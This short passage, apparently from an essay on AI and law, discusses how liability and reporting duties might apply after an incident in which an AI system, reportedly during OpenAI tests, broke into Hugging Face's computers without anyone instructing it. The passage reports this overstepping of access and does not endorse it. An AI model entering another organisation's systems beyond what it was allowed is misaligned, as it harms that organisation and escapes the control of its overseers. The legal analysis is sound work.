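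The same solution doesn't work for the break-in because, according to OpenAI, nobody there chose to attack Hugging Face or approved a plan to do so. A court could still hold the company responsible for running dangerous tests with too few safeguards. But lawmakers might also want companies to report such events promptly, and a law requiring this would have to describe the event. It could require a developer to notify the authorities whenever its system enters another organisation's computers without a person's instruction. This rule would place the duty on the developer, but it would have to make the system the subject of a verb to do so.
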